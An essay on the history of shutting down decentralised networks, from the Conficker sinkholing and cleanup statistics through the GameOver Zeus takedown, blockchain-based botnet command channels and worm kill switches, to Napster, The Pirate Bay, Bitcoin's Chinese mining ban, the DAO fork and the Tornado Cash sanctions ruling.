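Members of the group told The Rendon Group that their greatest success was keeping Conficker's makers from gaining control of the botnet. Nearly everyone interviewed agreed, although they were judging their own work. The makers had sent no update after variant E by the time of the 2010 review. But according to the review, they do not seem to have tried very hard, and the publicity may have scared them off. Some interviewees thought a determined attacker would have found another gap. The blocking clearly made the botnet harder to use, but we don't know whether it would have held against someone who kept trying.

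The Conficker Working Group saw its inability to clean the infected machines as its greatest failure. Interviewees called the failure "absolute" and "complete", and one thought the goal had been impossible from the start. In February, some members had believed they could "patch our way out of the problem", meaning they only had to hold off the worm's makers until removal tools reached everyone. But registering domains then took up most of their time. They also had no systematic way to contact internet providers. Some providers paid for help in cleaning their own customers' machines, but nobody paid for cleaning everyone's.

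The blocking also had to continue for as long as infected machines kept trying to contact the domain names. Members complained of burnout, and some national registries later stopped blocking variant C's names. One member had put off a task that would have taken six months because nobody expected the effort to last that long, and later regretted it.

### Infected addresses and infected machines

A sinkhole records internet addresses, and as with Code Red, the number of addresses can be higher or lower than the number of infected machines. The Shadowserver Foundation warned in Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP* that a single address "could represent 100, or 1/100" of an infection.

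News reports and even official documents often confused the number of infected computers with the number of unique addresses. Piscitello counts about seven million infected systems in October 2009, while eWeek describes the same figure as unique addresses. The Rendon Group estimated that some six million addresses represented between five and thirteen million computers. The count also depends on when people switch their computers on, so it can fall without any machines being cleaned. Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown* reports a drop from 6 million addresses on a Friday to 5.5 million over the weekend.

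The period over which addresses are counted makes the biggest difference. A German internet connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could appear as seven in a week, while a Dutch customer could keep the same address for months. Weekly totals would therefore have made Germany look far worse than it was. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) counts addresses hour by hour instead, since few machines change address within an hour. An hourly count misses every machine that is switched off or doesn't call in during that hour, but if it captures a roughly constant fraction of the total, it still shows how fast the total is falling.

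### Six years of cleaning up

Asghari and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, had the Working Group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. In most botnets, the number of infections depends on what both the operators and the defenders do. Conficker's makers had abandoned it, and the patches and sinkholes were in place by early 2009, so the later decline in infections mostly reflects people cleaning or replacing their computers.

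The researchers compared 62 countries. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind the same address, and Malaysia, whose data had unexplained gaps. They also removed sudden drops in the counts, most of which happened because a sinkhole was offline. They divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

They tried the standard epidemic models and gave them up, partly because those models assume that infection and removal rates stay constant, which is unrealistic over six years. In most countries the infections rose, leveled off around the end of 2010 as the worm ran out of new victims, and then fell by a steady percentage. From the peak onward, the researchers described the count with

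bots(t) = H·e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the height of the peak, t_P is the week it occurred, and γ (gamma) is the rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009 per week, which works out to 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37 percent a year. At that rate the number of infected machines halves every 18 months and takes almost ten years to fall to 1 percent of its peak. The slowest countries managed about 23 percent a year and the fastest more than 50. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak.

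Several governments and industry groups had set up national centers to speed up cleanup. Germany's, which opened in 2010, identified infected customers, notified them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call center. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had comparable programs. Asghari and colleagues expected these countries to clean up faster but found no sign that they did. A statistical test comparing their rates of decline with other countries' gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time.

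That doesn't prove the centers were useless. There were so few of them that the test could have detected only a large effect, and staff in Germany said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before its center opened. However, the researchers found that most of the infected machines in 2010 were on the networks of consumer internet providers, so infections in companies, which the centers did not serve, are unlikely to explain the result. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands also said they had passed the sinkhole data on to providers, which suggests that the centers had not ignored Conficker.

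The providers may not have acted on it. Notifying customers costs money, and a botnet that nobody controls doesn't look urgent, so cutting Conficker off may have weakened the case for removing it. The researchers consider the inaction a mistake, because a computer that still has Conficker is probably open to other attacks. They found that 15 percent of the addresses in the logs of GameOver Zeus, a more recent botnet, also appeared in their Conficker logs. Changing and shared addresses distort this figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent.

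Even providers that tried had trouble. Two in North America told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their computers. Licensing rules kept the providers from handing out a removal tool themselves, so they had to send customers to a series of websites.

The countries differed most in how many machines caught the worm. At the peak, the hourly count of infected machines ranged from 0.01 percent to over 1 percent of broadband subscribers, partly because some countries had more computers running Windows XP and Vista, the main versions Conficker could infect. After adjusting for this, Asghari and colleagues found that software piracy and a country's general level of computer development together explained 78 percent of the remaining variation. Countries with high piracy rates had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low rates,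 and countries with low development had peaks 2.2 times as high as those with high development. (High and low here mean one standard deviation above and below the average.) One likely reason for the effect of piracy is that people with unlicensed copies tend to turn off automatic updates.

These factors explain the size of the outbreak rather than the speed of the cleanup. The researchers tested whether people were getting rid of the worm by buying new computers, and found only a weak correlation. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of XP and Vista. The people who still had the worm were apparently less likely than average to replace their machines, and some of those machines may have been forgotten equipment with no regular user, where notices don't help much.

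Neglect of this kind is still common. In 2024, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) counted 117,300 infected systems in the country. According to CSA's *A Decade of Strengthening Singapore's Cyber Defence Amid Escalating Threats*, most had old malware with a readily available remedy. The count rose to 284,300 in 2025, though CSA attributes part of the increase to better detection.

### The latest counts

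The sinkholes kept recording Conficker infections after the Delft study ended. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared, which would be 2015. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* reports about 600,000.

The most recent worldwide figure appears to be from about 2020, when the antivirus company Bitdefender was recording up to 150,000 detections a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*. A detection, yet another measure, means that antivirus software noticed the worm on a customer's computer, perhaps while blocking it. One infected machine can set off many detections on neighboring computers. The figure leaves out computers without antivirus software, where Conficker is most likely to survive.

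If the number of infected machines had kept falling by 37 percent a year from a million in late 2014, fewer than 5,000 would be left at the end of 2026. The true number is probably higher, because as owners clean or replace their computers, the machines that remain infected are increasingly those nobody looks after. Even a few of these can cause trouble. One administrator, investigating a law firm's faulty internet telephones, found old Windows XP computers infected with Conficker on the same network as the conference rooms. He told eWeek, "One infected machine will bang on all the others on the network."

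## Botnets without a central server, and the kill switches that worked

Conficker's copies could pass updates directly to one another, but the worm relied mainly on its lists of domains. Other criminals have built botnets that depend on direct connections, and some now post their commands on a public blockchain, so what defenders have to seize depends on the botnet's design.

### One server or many peers

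In the simplest design, every infected computer gets its instructions from one server or a handful. *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (2014), an FBI statement to a federal court, describes this design as easy to run but very vulnerable, because anything that separates the computers from the server frees them from the criminals' control. Whoever takes over the server's address can also answer in its place. American authorities did this in 2011 with Coreflood, a botnet that stole passwords. The court found in the *Coreflood Preliminary Injunction* that a substitute server could stop the program from running on infected computers. The server's instruction to quit stopped Coreflood only until the computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating it.

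In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected computer stores a list of some of the others and regularly asks them for new orders and more addresses. An order given to a few machines gradually reaches the rest, and seizing any one machine makes almost no difference. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of these botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, describes a weakness in this design. The machines have to cooperate with other machines whose identity they can't check, because checking would require a central authority. Defenders can therefore join the network by posing as infected machines.

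Joining a botnet's network doesn't usually let researchers give it orders. Storm, which appeared in 2007, was an exception because it accepted commands from anyone, and researchers showed in 2008 that they could run any program on its machines. By late 2012, every active botnet in the survey checked commands for a signature made with its operators' secret key, as Conficker did.

### Counting the members

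Rossow and colleagues measured eleven active botnets over 24 hours in November 2012. They used a crawler on all eleven, a program that requests lists of other members from a few known members, contacts everyone on those lists, and repeats the process. They also used sensors on seven of the botnets. A sensor is a computer that poses as an infected machine and waits for others to contact it. They had set up the sensors three weeks earlier so that many members would have them on their lists.

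A crawler can't reach a computer behind a home router or company firewall that blocks incoming connections, but the computer still connects to other machines, and a sensor on many bots' peer lists receives those connections. In the larger of two Sality botnets, the sensor found 912,090 addresses, about 40 times as many as the crawler's 22,351. For ZeroAccess, whose peer lists included machines behind firewalls, the sensors found at most about twice as many addresses as the crawlers.

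As with Code Red and Conficker, the number of IP addresses isn't the number of infected machines. The GameOver Zeus botnet gave every infected computer a fixed identifier, so the researchers could compare the two counts. Their sensor logged 193,495 addresses in a day but only about 140,000 identifiers. The botnet's membership also kept changing, with up to 25,000 new infections on some days, so a list of infected machines was out of date before anyone had finished it.

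### Which botnets resisted

To disable a peer-to-peer botnet, defenders try to replace the entries in the infected machines' peer lists until the only reachable machine on each list is a sinkhole. They could also isolate the infected machines by cutting their connections, but Rossow and colleagues regard that as a last resort because defenders would lose contact with the machines too and couldn't record which ones need cleaning.

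The researchers tested their methods on live botnets and found large differences in how well they resisted disruption. Kelihos, which sent spam, let outsiders replace a machine's whole peer list at once. Defenders had sinkholed two versions of it, in September 2011 and March 2012, but a third was already running. ZeroAccess always gave priority to the newest peers, so feeding it false ones was also fairly easy, and it had no backup channel. Yet it was one of the longest-lived botnets in the survey. A botnet's age is therefore weak evidence that it is hard to stop, since it may only mean that nobody has seriously tried.

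Sality was much harder to sinkhole. Each machine scored the others by how correctly they responded and kept those with high scores. The researchers' sinkholes also earned high scores, but they couldn't displace the other high-scoring members from the lists kept by machines behind firewalls. Rossow and colleagues called the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing". Sality kept its command channel for another thirteen years, until the 2026 operation.

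GameOver Zeus automatically blocked any address that contacted it too often, which slowed the researchers down. As a backup, a machine that had received no update for seven days tried a list of old addresses and then a set of 1,000 domains that changed every week. Redirecting the machines would therefore work only briefly unless the domain registries also acted.

### The GameOver Zeus takedown

GameOver Zeus stole bank passwords and used them to transfer money abroad. Peterson puts the losses at more than $100 million in the United States alone, including one transfer of $6.9 million. Researchers estimated that 500,000 to a million computers were infected, about 250,000 of them active at any one time. Several thousand of the infected computers relayed orders and stolen data between the others and the criminals' own servers.

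The operators could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours, and had repeatedly done so after researchers interfered with it or published its weaknesses. Defenders therefore had to prepare in secret and block the direct connections, the relays and the weekly domains at the same time. *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks* (Caldwell, 2014) describes the sequence of actions. On May 7, 2014, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk. On May 19, American prosecutors obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian they accused of running the botnet. On May 28, a federal court in Pittsburgh issued civil orders under laws against fraud and the interception of communications.

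The orders allowed the government to set up a substitute server and redirect infected computers to it. A separate order let the FBI record the computers' addresses so that others could help the owners, but it did not let the FBI read anything on the machines. The court also ordered four American registries to redirect the weekly domains. Some of the domains ended in .ru, which is controlled by Russia's registry, and an American court can't give that registry orders. *Botnet Takedowns* (Addis and Garrick, 2014), a presentation by two people who worked on the operation, reports that the Russian registry blocked the names anyway. As a precaution, the court had also ordered 20 American internet providers to block them.

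The seizures began early on Friday, May 30. Over the weekend, police took servers in Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Some of these were used for Cryptolocker, a program that encrypted victims' files for ransom and often arrived through GameOver Zeus. Addis and Garrick count 11 countries rather than seven. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* gives the same number for the countries besides the United States that sent police.

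Meanwhile, security companies attacked the direct connections between infected machines. The botnet's signatures proved who had written a message but not when, so anyone who had recorded a genuine message could send it again. Addis and Garrick describe the attack as a replay of this kind. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) adds that the defenders spread a list of peers that tied the infected machines to the sinkhole and kept the criminals from adding new ones. The criminals fought back as the attack unfolded. Europol staff in The Hague worked the early shift and an FBI team in the United States the late one, and by Monday more than 300,000 computers were free of the botnet.

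Two days later, CrowdStrike gave a much higher figure of over two million and called it a lower bound. This is hard to reconcile with Peterson's estimate of at most a million infections, but CrowdStrike warned that researchers' monitoring tools and earlier attacks had filled the network with misleading traffic.

*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reports that about six weeks after the operation, all or nearly all the active machines were contacting only the substitute server, and the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent. More than two-thirds still had the program. Many machines had stayed infected with Conficker too, but cleaning was much faster this time. At the median country's rate, Conficker took over nine months to shrink that much. Addis and Garrick report a two-thirds drop in British addresses reaching the sinkhole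 and a rush to install antivirus tools after heavy press coverage. Owners have more reason to remove a program that they read empties bank accounts than a worm that nobody controls.

The court orders also needed renewal, because infected machines kept computing new domains. In August 2015, nearly fifteen months after the takedown, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania gave the registries new instructions in its *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015). By then, ICANN had arranged for the Russian names to be blocked, so the American providers no longer had to block them. Addis and Garrick ended their presentation by asking what would happen when the orders expired.

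On July 10, Krebs on Security (2014) reported a new version of GameOver Zeus without peer-to-peer code. It hid its servers behind a changing set of hijacked computers and used a weekly list of domains as a backup. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-Emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* (2014) describes how the company's researchers took over one of the domains and received connections from 177 infected machines in twelve hours. The criminals still had their program, but they had lost hundreds of thousands of machines and had to rebuild the botnet.

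### Orders on a blockchain

GameOver Zeus needed domains to recover, and registries could withhold them. Criminals can avoid relying on registries by storing orders or code on a blockchain. They pay a small fee to put this material in a smart contract, a program on the public ledger, and their malware reads it for free. Nobody else can normally change or delete the contract's contents. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has used hacked websites to spread password-stealing programs this way since late 2023.

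In the best-documented case from 2025, North Korean hackers pose as recruiters, invite software developers to a job interview and set a coding test whose files contain malware. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) reports that since February 2025 this malware has fetched its next stages from two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Ethereum. No court could order anyone to take down this command channel. The hackers changed one smart contract more than 20 times in its first four months, at an average cost of $1.37 a change, or roughly $30 in total.

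Other criminals have since adopted the method. The Kimwolf botnet also gets its orders through Ethereum. In 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed Aeternum, a botnet program that reads its orders from the Polygon blockchain. One copy of the program used 22 contracts. In May 2026, Trend Micro examined an attack that relied on four contracts with the same owner. The oldest contract had been in place for nearly a year.

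Defenders can still block the malware's route to the ledger. Reading a blockchain independently means running a node, a computer with its own copy of the ledger, which takes a lot of storage and is easy to notice. The groups that Kojusner and colleagues studied instead had their malware send queries to companies that run nodes for other people, and those companies can refuse to answer. Some acted quickly when the researchers contacted them, but several never responded. The North Korean malware also queried several services at once, so losing one made little difference. Defenders would have to persuade the companies one by one, as the Conficker Working Group did with registries, and the channel could stay open if even one company didn't cooperate.

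The rest of an attack often depends on ordinary companies too. Aeternum downloaded files from the code-sharing site GitHub and sent stolen data through the messaging service Telegram, and both can close accounts. An organization can also block dangerous downloads, or the addresses of known blockchain services, on its own computers. Aeternum's encryption was so weak that Unit 42 could read its orders, but the researchers couldn't use this to change them.

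Defenders also can no longer use a sinkhole to record the addresses of infected machines. Reading a smart contract leaves no public trace, and only the company that answers the request can see which computer sent it. Finding the infected machines therefore also depends on that company's help.

### WannaCry and the unregistered address

The GameOver Zeus defenders could reach the infected machines but could not make the program delete itself. A kill switch needs both a channel that reaches the copies and someone who can send a signal that makes them stop. The Xerox researchers had built a kill switch into their program. Since 2017, people have stopped several programs they did not write, because they had obtained a working signal through luck, legal authority or the makers' own key.

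In May 2017, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that the worm infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, with infections doubling about every 1.2 hours.

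Before encrypting anything, each copy of the worm tried to load a web page at a long gibberish address, and it stopped if the page loaded. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed it in the code and registered it for a small fee. He didn't know at first that this would halt the worm. Nobody is sure why the check was there. Hutchins later said the code showed signs that the worm had got out before it was ready. Halstead and Righetti suggest that its makers may also have wanted some control over how far it spread.

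The kill switch worked only where a copy of the worm could reach the page. Some internet providers and companies may have blocked the address because they thought it was part of the attack, which would have let the worm keep encrypting files on their networks. Blocking the worm's domains had been the right response to Conficker, but defenders facing a new worm can't always tell whether blocking an address it contacts will help or do harm.

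The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that the registered address prevented 14 to 16 million infections. But this figure includes reinfections, so the address must have protected fewer computers than that.

### NotPetya and the cost of worse versions

NotPetya, which Russia released in June 2017, used the same leaked code but had no remote kill switch. It displayed a ransom demand, although victims could not recover their files by paying. Researchers found a vaccine, a file with a certain name that would keep the worm from running on a computer, but someone had to put the file on each machine before the worm arrived.

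About three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, but the worm also spread through the networks of foreign companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

Halstead and Righetti estimate NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion. They rely mostly on an academic study that added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses that depended on them. The study understates the damage by leaving out governments and Ukrainian companies, but also overstates it by counting sales that moved to a competitor. A rougher calculation, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives only $2.6 billion.

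Halstead and Righetti's range for WannaCry, $1 billion to $4 billion, is less certain. They get the upper end by assuming that each infection cost as much as one of NotPetya's, although WannaCry did less damage to each computer. They get the lower end by scaling up the costs at English hospitals, using assumptions they call highly subjective. In a footnote, they scale the same hospital figure by its share of the health service's budget and get $4.4 billion, more than the top of their range.

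Halstead and Righetti also estimate the damage that a worse attack could have done in 2017. If WannaCry had had no kill switch, no patch had existed and infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, it would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers in another 13 hours. At the same cost per infection, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion. They reject this figure because a worm slows down as it runs out of targets, people disconnect their machines, and a company that has already stopped work loses little more when its remaining computers fail. Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, with tens of millions of infected computers, put the damage at $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on a figure on the order of $100 billion.

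The trillion-dollar calculation doesn't measure what Hutchins saved, because it removes the patch as well as the kill switch, and many owners had installed the patch in the two months before the attack. The $100 billion figure also covers a version of NotPetya designed to spread worldwide, which no web address could have stopped. For a comparable worm today, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, because computers have become harder to infect.

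### Removal by the program's own commands

In three later cases, someone used a program's own update or command channel to disable or delete it.

Emotet spread by email and installed other criminals' programs for a fee. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of its servers. German police then used the botnet's own channel to send an update that connected the copies to police servers and made them uninstall themselves on April 25. The update did not remove the other programs Emotet had installed, so owners who did nothing could still have a serious infection. Emotet came back in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed new copies on computers it already controlled. Removing the old copies had not prevented someone from building a new botnet with the same code.

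PlugX is a spying tool associated with Chinese state hackers. One version spread on memory sticks, and its operators later abandoned the server it contacted. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia acquired that server's IP address for $7 and began receiving connections from around 100,000 IP addresses a day. PlugX had a command for deleting itself and, unlike Conficker, didn't require commands to carry its makers' digital signature.

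Sekoia could technically remove PlugX, but it had no right to alter strangers' computers in more than 170 countries. It offered to help national authorities decide whether to remove it in their own countries. French authorities started deleting PlugX in July 2024. The FBI obtained court warrants and had removed it from about 4,250 computers in the United States by January 2025. The command couldn't reach computers that were offline or clean memory sticks that weren't plugged in.

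Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers and video recorders that appeared in 2019. Its machines accepted only instructions signed with the makers' secret key, so defenders could watch the network but not command it. In August 2023 most of it went silent, first in India and about a week later in China. In September, researchers at the security company ESET found that someone had sent out an update that shut Mozi down, replaced it on the device and closed some of the ways outsiders could get in.

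The update carried a valid signature. ESET concluded that Mozi's makers had sent it, but could not determine whether they did so by choice or because the Chinese police forced them to.

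## File sharing and blockchains: networks kept alive by willing users

People install file-sharing programs and blockchain software on purpose, whereas most owners of the machines in Conficker and Mozi didn't know they were running anything and would have been glad to get rid of it. As long as people want a program, they don't remove it, so the removal rate δ in the epidemic equation stays close to zero, and anyone who loses a copy can install another. Authorities have to find a person or company they can order to stop, but some networks have no person or company whose compliance would shut them down.

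### Napster and its index

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) describes how it worked. Each user's program sent the names of the music files on that computer to Napster's servers, which added them to an index of files available from users who were online. A user searched by title or artist, and a server returned the matching file names. When the user picked one, the server supplied the internet address of the computer that had the file, and the two computers connected directly, so the music never passed through Napster's servers.

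Earlier music sites had stored songs centrally, often on university or company servers, and soon disappeared when copyright owners threatened the hosts. Napster didn't store the songs, but it still ran the index. Record companies sued, and the trial court found that as much as 87 percent of the files might be under copyright. After the appeals court largely sided with the record companies in February 2001, the trial court ordered Napster to block their songs. Napster took the service down that July to improve its filters and never reopened it in the old form. The trial court also ordered it to keep file transfers off until it complied fully. *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002) upheld that order on appeal. Napster settled for about $26 million and declared bankruptcy, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*.

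### Gnutella, BitTorrent and The Pirate Bay

Two programmers at Nullsoft, a company owned by AOL, released Gnutella in March 2000. AOL withdrew it within about a day, but people had already downloaded it, and other programmers worked out how it communicated and wrote their own versions. Gnutella has no index, so a computer sends a search to the few others it is connected to, and they pass it on to their own neighbors. To join, a user needs only the address of one computer already on the network.

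BitTorrent, which followed in 2001, cuts a file into pieces, and people who are still downloading the file pass the pieces they have to one another. At first they needed a server called a tracker to find others who had the file, but since 2005 their own computers have been able to find them without one. BitTorrent has no search function, so people find files through websites, of which The Pirate Bay is the best known.

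On May 31, 2006, Swedish police raided The Pirate Bay's hosting company in Stockholm and took its servers. The site was back within three days, running from the Netherlands. In 2009, a Swedish court sentenced four men connected with the site to prison, but the site stayed online. After another raid in December 2014, it was offline for about seven weeks, but other people were running copies of it within days.

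The Pirate Bay was as central to its users as Napster's index had been, but it was much easier to replace. Napster's index changed whenever someone logged on or off, so a copy would have been useless within the hour. The Pirate Bay's entries described the files rather than the people sharing them, so each entry stayed valid as long as anyone was sharing that file. In 2012 one user copied the entire index into a file of about 90 megabytes.

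### The darknet argument

Four Microsoft employees, including Biddle and England, had argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* in 2002 that shutting down such services would not end file sharing. They used "darknet" for all the ways people copy files without permission, including passing discs between friends. They assumed that some users will always be able to copy anything sold to the mass market, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link those people.

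A darknet needs ways to add, carry, store and search for files, and devices to play them. Ordinary commerce supplies most of these, including hard disks and internet connections, which nobody is going to ban. Biddle and colleagues conclude that legal action can remove only the worldwide search. People would then go back to sharing within groups of friends, where encryption would make their sharing very hard to observe. Most people belong to several groups, such as a family, a dormitory or a former school, so a few enthusiasts could spread a popular film between them. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) summarizes the argument that there is no way to stop file sharing "as long as people want to share files".

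The argument is strongest for popular files. Someone looking for an obscure recording needs to search strangers' computers, and the paper accepts that small groups would give a poorer service. It also describes how a network can shrink without anyone shutting it down. As Napster blocked more songs, people left and took their files with them, which gave the rest less reason to stay. So authorities can greatly reduce the use of a network by making it less useful. The paper similarly advised record companies to compete on convenience and price, because a song with copying restrictions is worth less to a buyer than the free version.

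### Removing the hubs

Whether a network without a center can be broken depends partly on how its links are distributed. In 2000, three physicists, Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two simulated networks with 10,000 members (nodes) and 20,000 links each. In one, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about the same number. They grew the other one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to connect to nodes that already had many links. If node i has k_i links, the chance that a new link goes to it is

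k_i / Σ_j k_j

where the sum runs over all existing nodes. This rule produces a few hubs with very many links, while most nodes have only a few. The share of nodes with k links falls as 1/k³, so nodes with ten times as many links are a thousand times rarer.

The researchers then deleted nodes and measured the average number of steps between the remaining ones. When they deleted 5 percent of the hub network at random, the distance didn't change, because nearly all the deleted nodes had few links. When they deleted the 5 percent with the most links, the distance doubled. When they deleted about 18 percent in this way, the hub network broke into small pieces. The evenly linked network broke up at about 28 percent, and it made little difference whether they deleted nodes at random or started with the most linked.

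Real networks were more fragile. One map of the internet had 6,209 nodes, each representing a whole network, such as an internet provider's. Deleting the best-connected 2.5 percent of nodes more than tripled the distance between those that remained, and deleting about 3 percent, or fewer than 200 networks, broke the map into separate pieces. The same concentration of connections in a few networks had helped the defenders in the simulated Code Red outbreak, where filters at 40 large providers were enough to contain the worm.

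The result implies that suing or disconnecting users at random does almost nothing to shut down a network, while removing a small, well-chosen group can break it up. But in the simulations nobody replaced a deleted hub, whereas The Pirate Bay was back online in three days. Breaking up a network also leaves every copy in place, so the network can work again as soon as someone reconnects the pieces.

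Gnutella did have hubs. Most users downloaded without sharing anything, and a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files. Biddle and colleagues observed that many of the powerful computers were on fast lines at universities and companies, whose managers would remove them if asked. Anyone could also see the internet addresses of people who shared files, so copyright owners could find the most active sharers and sue them. Biddle and colleagues expected the threat of removals and lawsuits to hurt Gnutella badly until enough homes had fast connections to replace the lost machines.

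Starting in 2003, the American record industry took legal action against some 35,000 people for sharing files, but in 2008 it gave up suing individuals on that scale. In October 2010, a court in New York ordered the company behind LimeWire, the most popular Gnutella program, to disable the program. Within weeks, anonymous programmers released a version without the parts that let the company control it.

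### Bitcoin after China's ban

Blockchains add a financial reason to keep the network running. On Bitcoin, thousands of computers store a full copy of the ledger, and others, called miners, compete to add the next block of transactions by guessing numbers until one produces a valid block. The winner receives new coins. Every 2,016 blocks, the software makes the guessing easier or harder so that a block appears about every ten minutes.

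In early 2021 nearly half of this computing power was in China, according to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In May the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and over the following weeks provinces ordered mines to close. Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July. Blocks slowed to an average of nearly 14 minutes each, and on July 3 the software lowered the difficulty by 28 percent, the largest cut in Bitcoin's history. The cut raised the earnings of every miner still running, and Chinese miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. By the end of the year computing power had returned to about its level before the crackdown.

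The ban didn't fully stop mining in China either. The Cambridge estimates put the country's share of mining at zero in July and August 2021 and at about a fifth from September. Machines don't come back that quickly, so the researchers thought it likely that many miners had kept working in secret and disguised their location.

China's ban shows that one large country could not stop Bitcoin while others let the miners in. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a ban that many countries imposed at once. If 90 percent of the computing power had vanished overnight, each block would have taken about 100 minutes and the next adjustment up to 20 weeks. The ledger would have survived on its users' computers, but few people would have wanted to pay with Bitcoin, and an attacker could have overpowered the remaining miners at a tenth of the earlier cost.

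### The DAO

The people who run a blockchain can also agree to change it. In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. On June 17 a thief used a flaw in the contract to withdraw the same money repeatedly before the contract updated its records, and took 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the thief from spending the ether for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to debate how to respond.

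Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners refuse any transaction touching the stolen ether. They dropped the idea when researchers found that attackers could use the new rule to flood the network. They then wrote a version of the software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Nobody could force anyone to install it. In an informal poll that counted votes by ether held, 87 percent of the vote was in favor, though the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether. Most miners and exchanges installed the new version on July 20, which reversed the theft for them.

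A minority objected on principle to rewriting the ledger and kept running the old software. Their chain, now called Ethereum Classic, might have died for lack of miners, but within days the exchange Poloniex let people trade its coins, which made mining it profitable. The majority could correct its own ledger but could not shut down Ethereum Classic, which still exists and where the thief kept the money.

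### Tornado Cash in court

Tornado Cash was the hardest case for a government trying to shut a network down. It is a set of smart contracts that hides where money on a blockchain came from. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, in a pool along with a code computed from a secret number. To withdraw the money later, the user gives the contract a mathematical proof that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the contract pays 100 ether to a new address. If enough people are using the pool, an onlooker can't tell which depositor is withdrawing.

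At first, the developers could change the pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove at least 20 of the contracts. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from dealing with it. According to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, the Treasury accused it of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million that the North Korean hacking group Lazarus had stolen.

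Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury for sanctioning the service. One had used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. The six lost in August 2023 but won on appeal in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) defined property for the appeals court as something a person can own, and said ownership includes at least some control and normally the right to keep others out. The court held that Tornado Cash's pool contracts aren't property, because nobody can change them, switch them off or stop anyone from using them, so the Treasury had no power to block them.

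The Treasury replied that its own rules define property to include contracts and services of any kind. Willett answered that everything on the Treasury's list was something people can own. The Treasury also compared the pools to patents, which earn their owners money, but the fees in Tornado Cash came from separate contracts that its developers could still change. Willett added that the sanctions weren't stopping the North Koreans from withdrawing their money, and that Congress could update the 1977 law.

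The ruling depends on what any one person can do. Ethereum's users as a group could remove the pools by installing new software, as they did to reverse the DAO theft. But no court can easily order thousands of strangers in many countries to do that, and the users did not try to do it themselves.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash on March 21, 2025. It cited its review of the "novel legal and policy issues", according to the law firm Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*.

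### What the sanctions did to Tornado Cash

A common objection to calling such networks unstoppable is that they are less distributed than they look. People reach them through websites, exchanges and other companies that governments can pressure. During the two and a half years that Tornado Cash was under sanctions, its main websites went offline and some exchanges refused transactions involving its addresses, but its contracts kept working for anyone who could reach them by other means.

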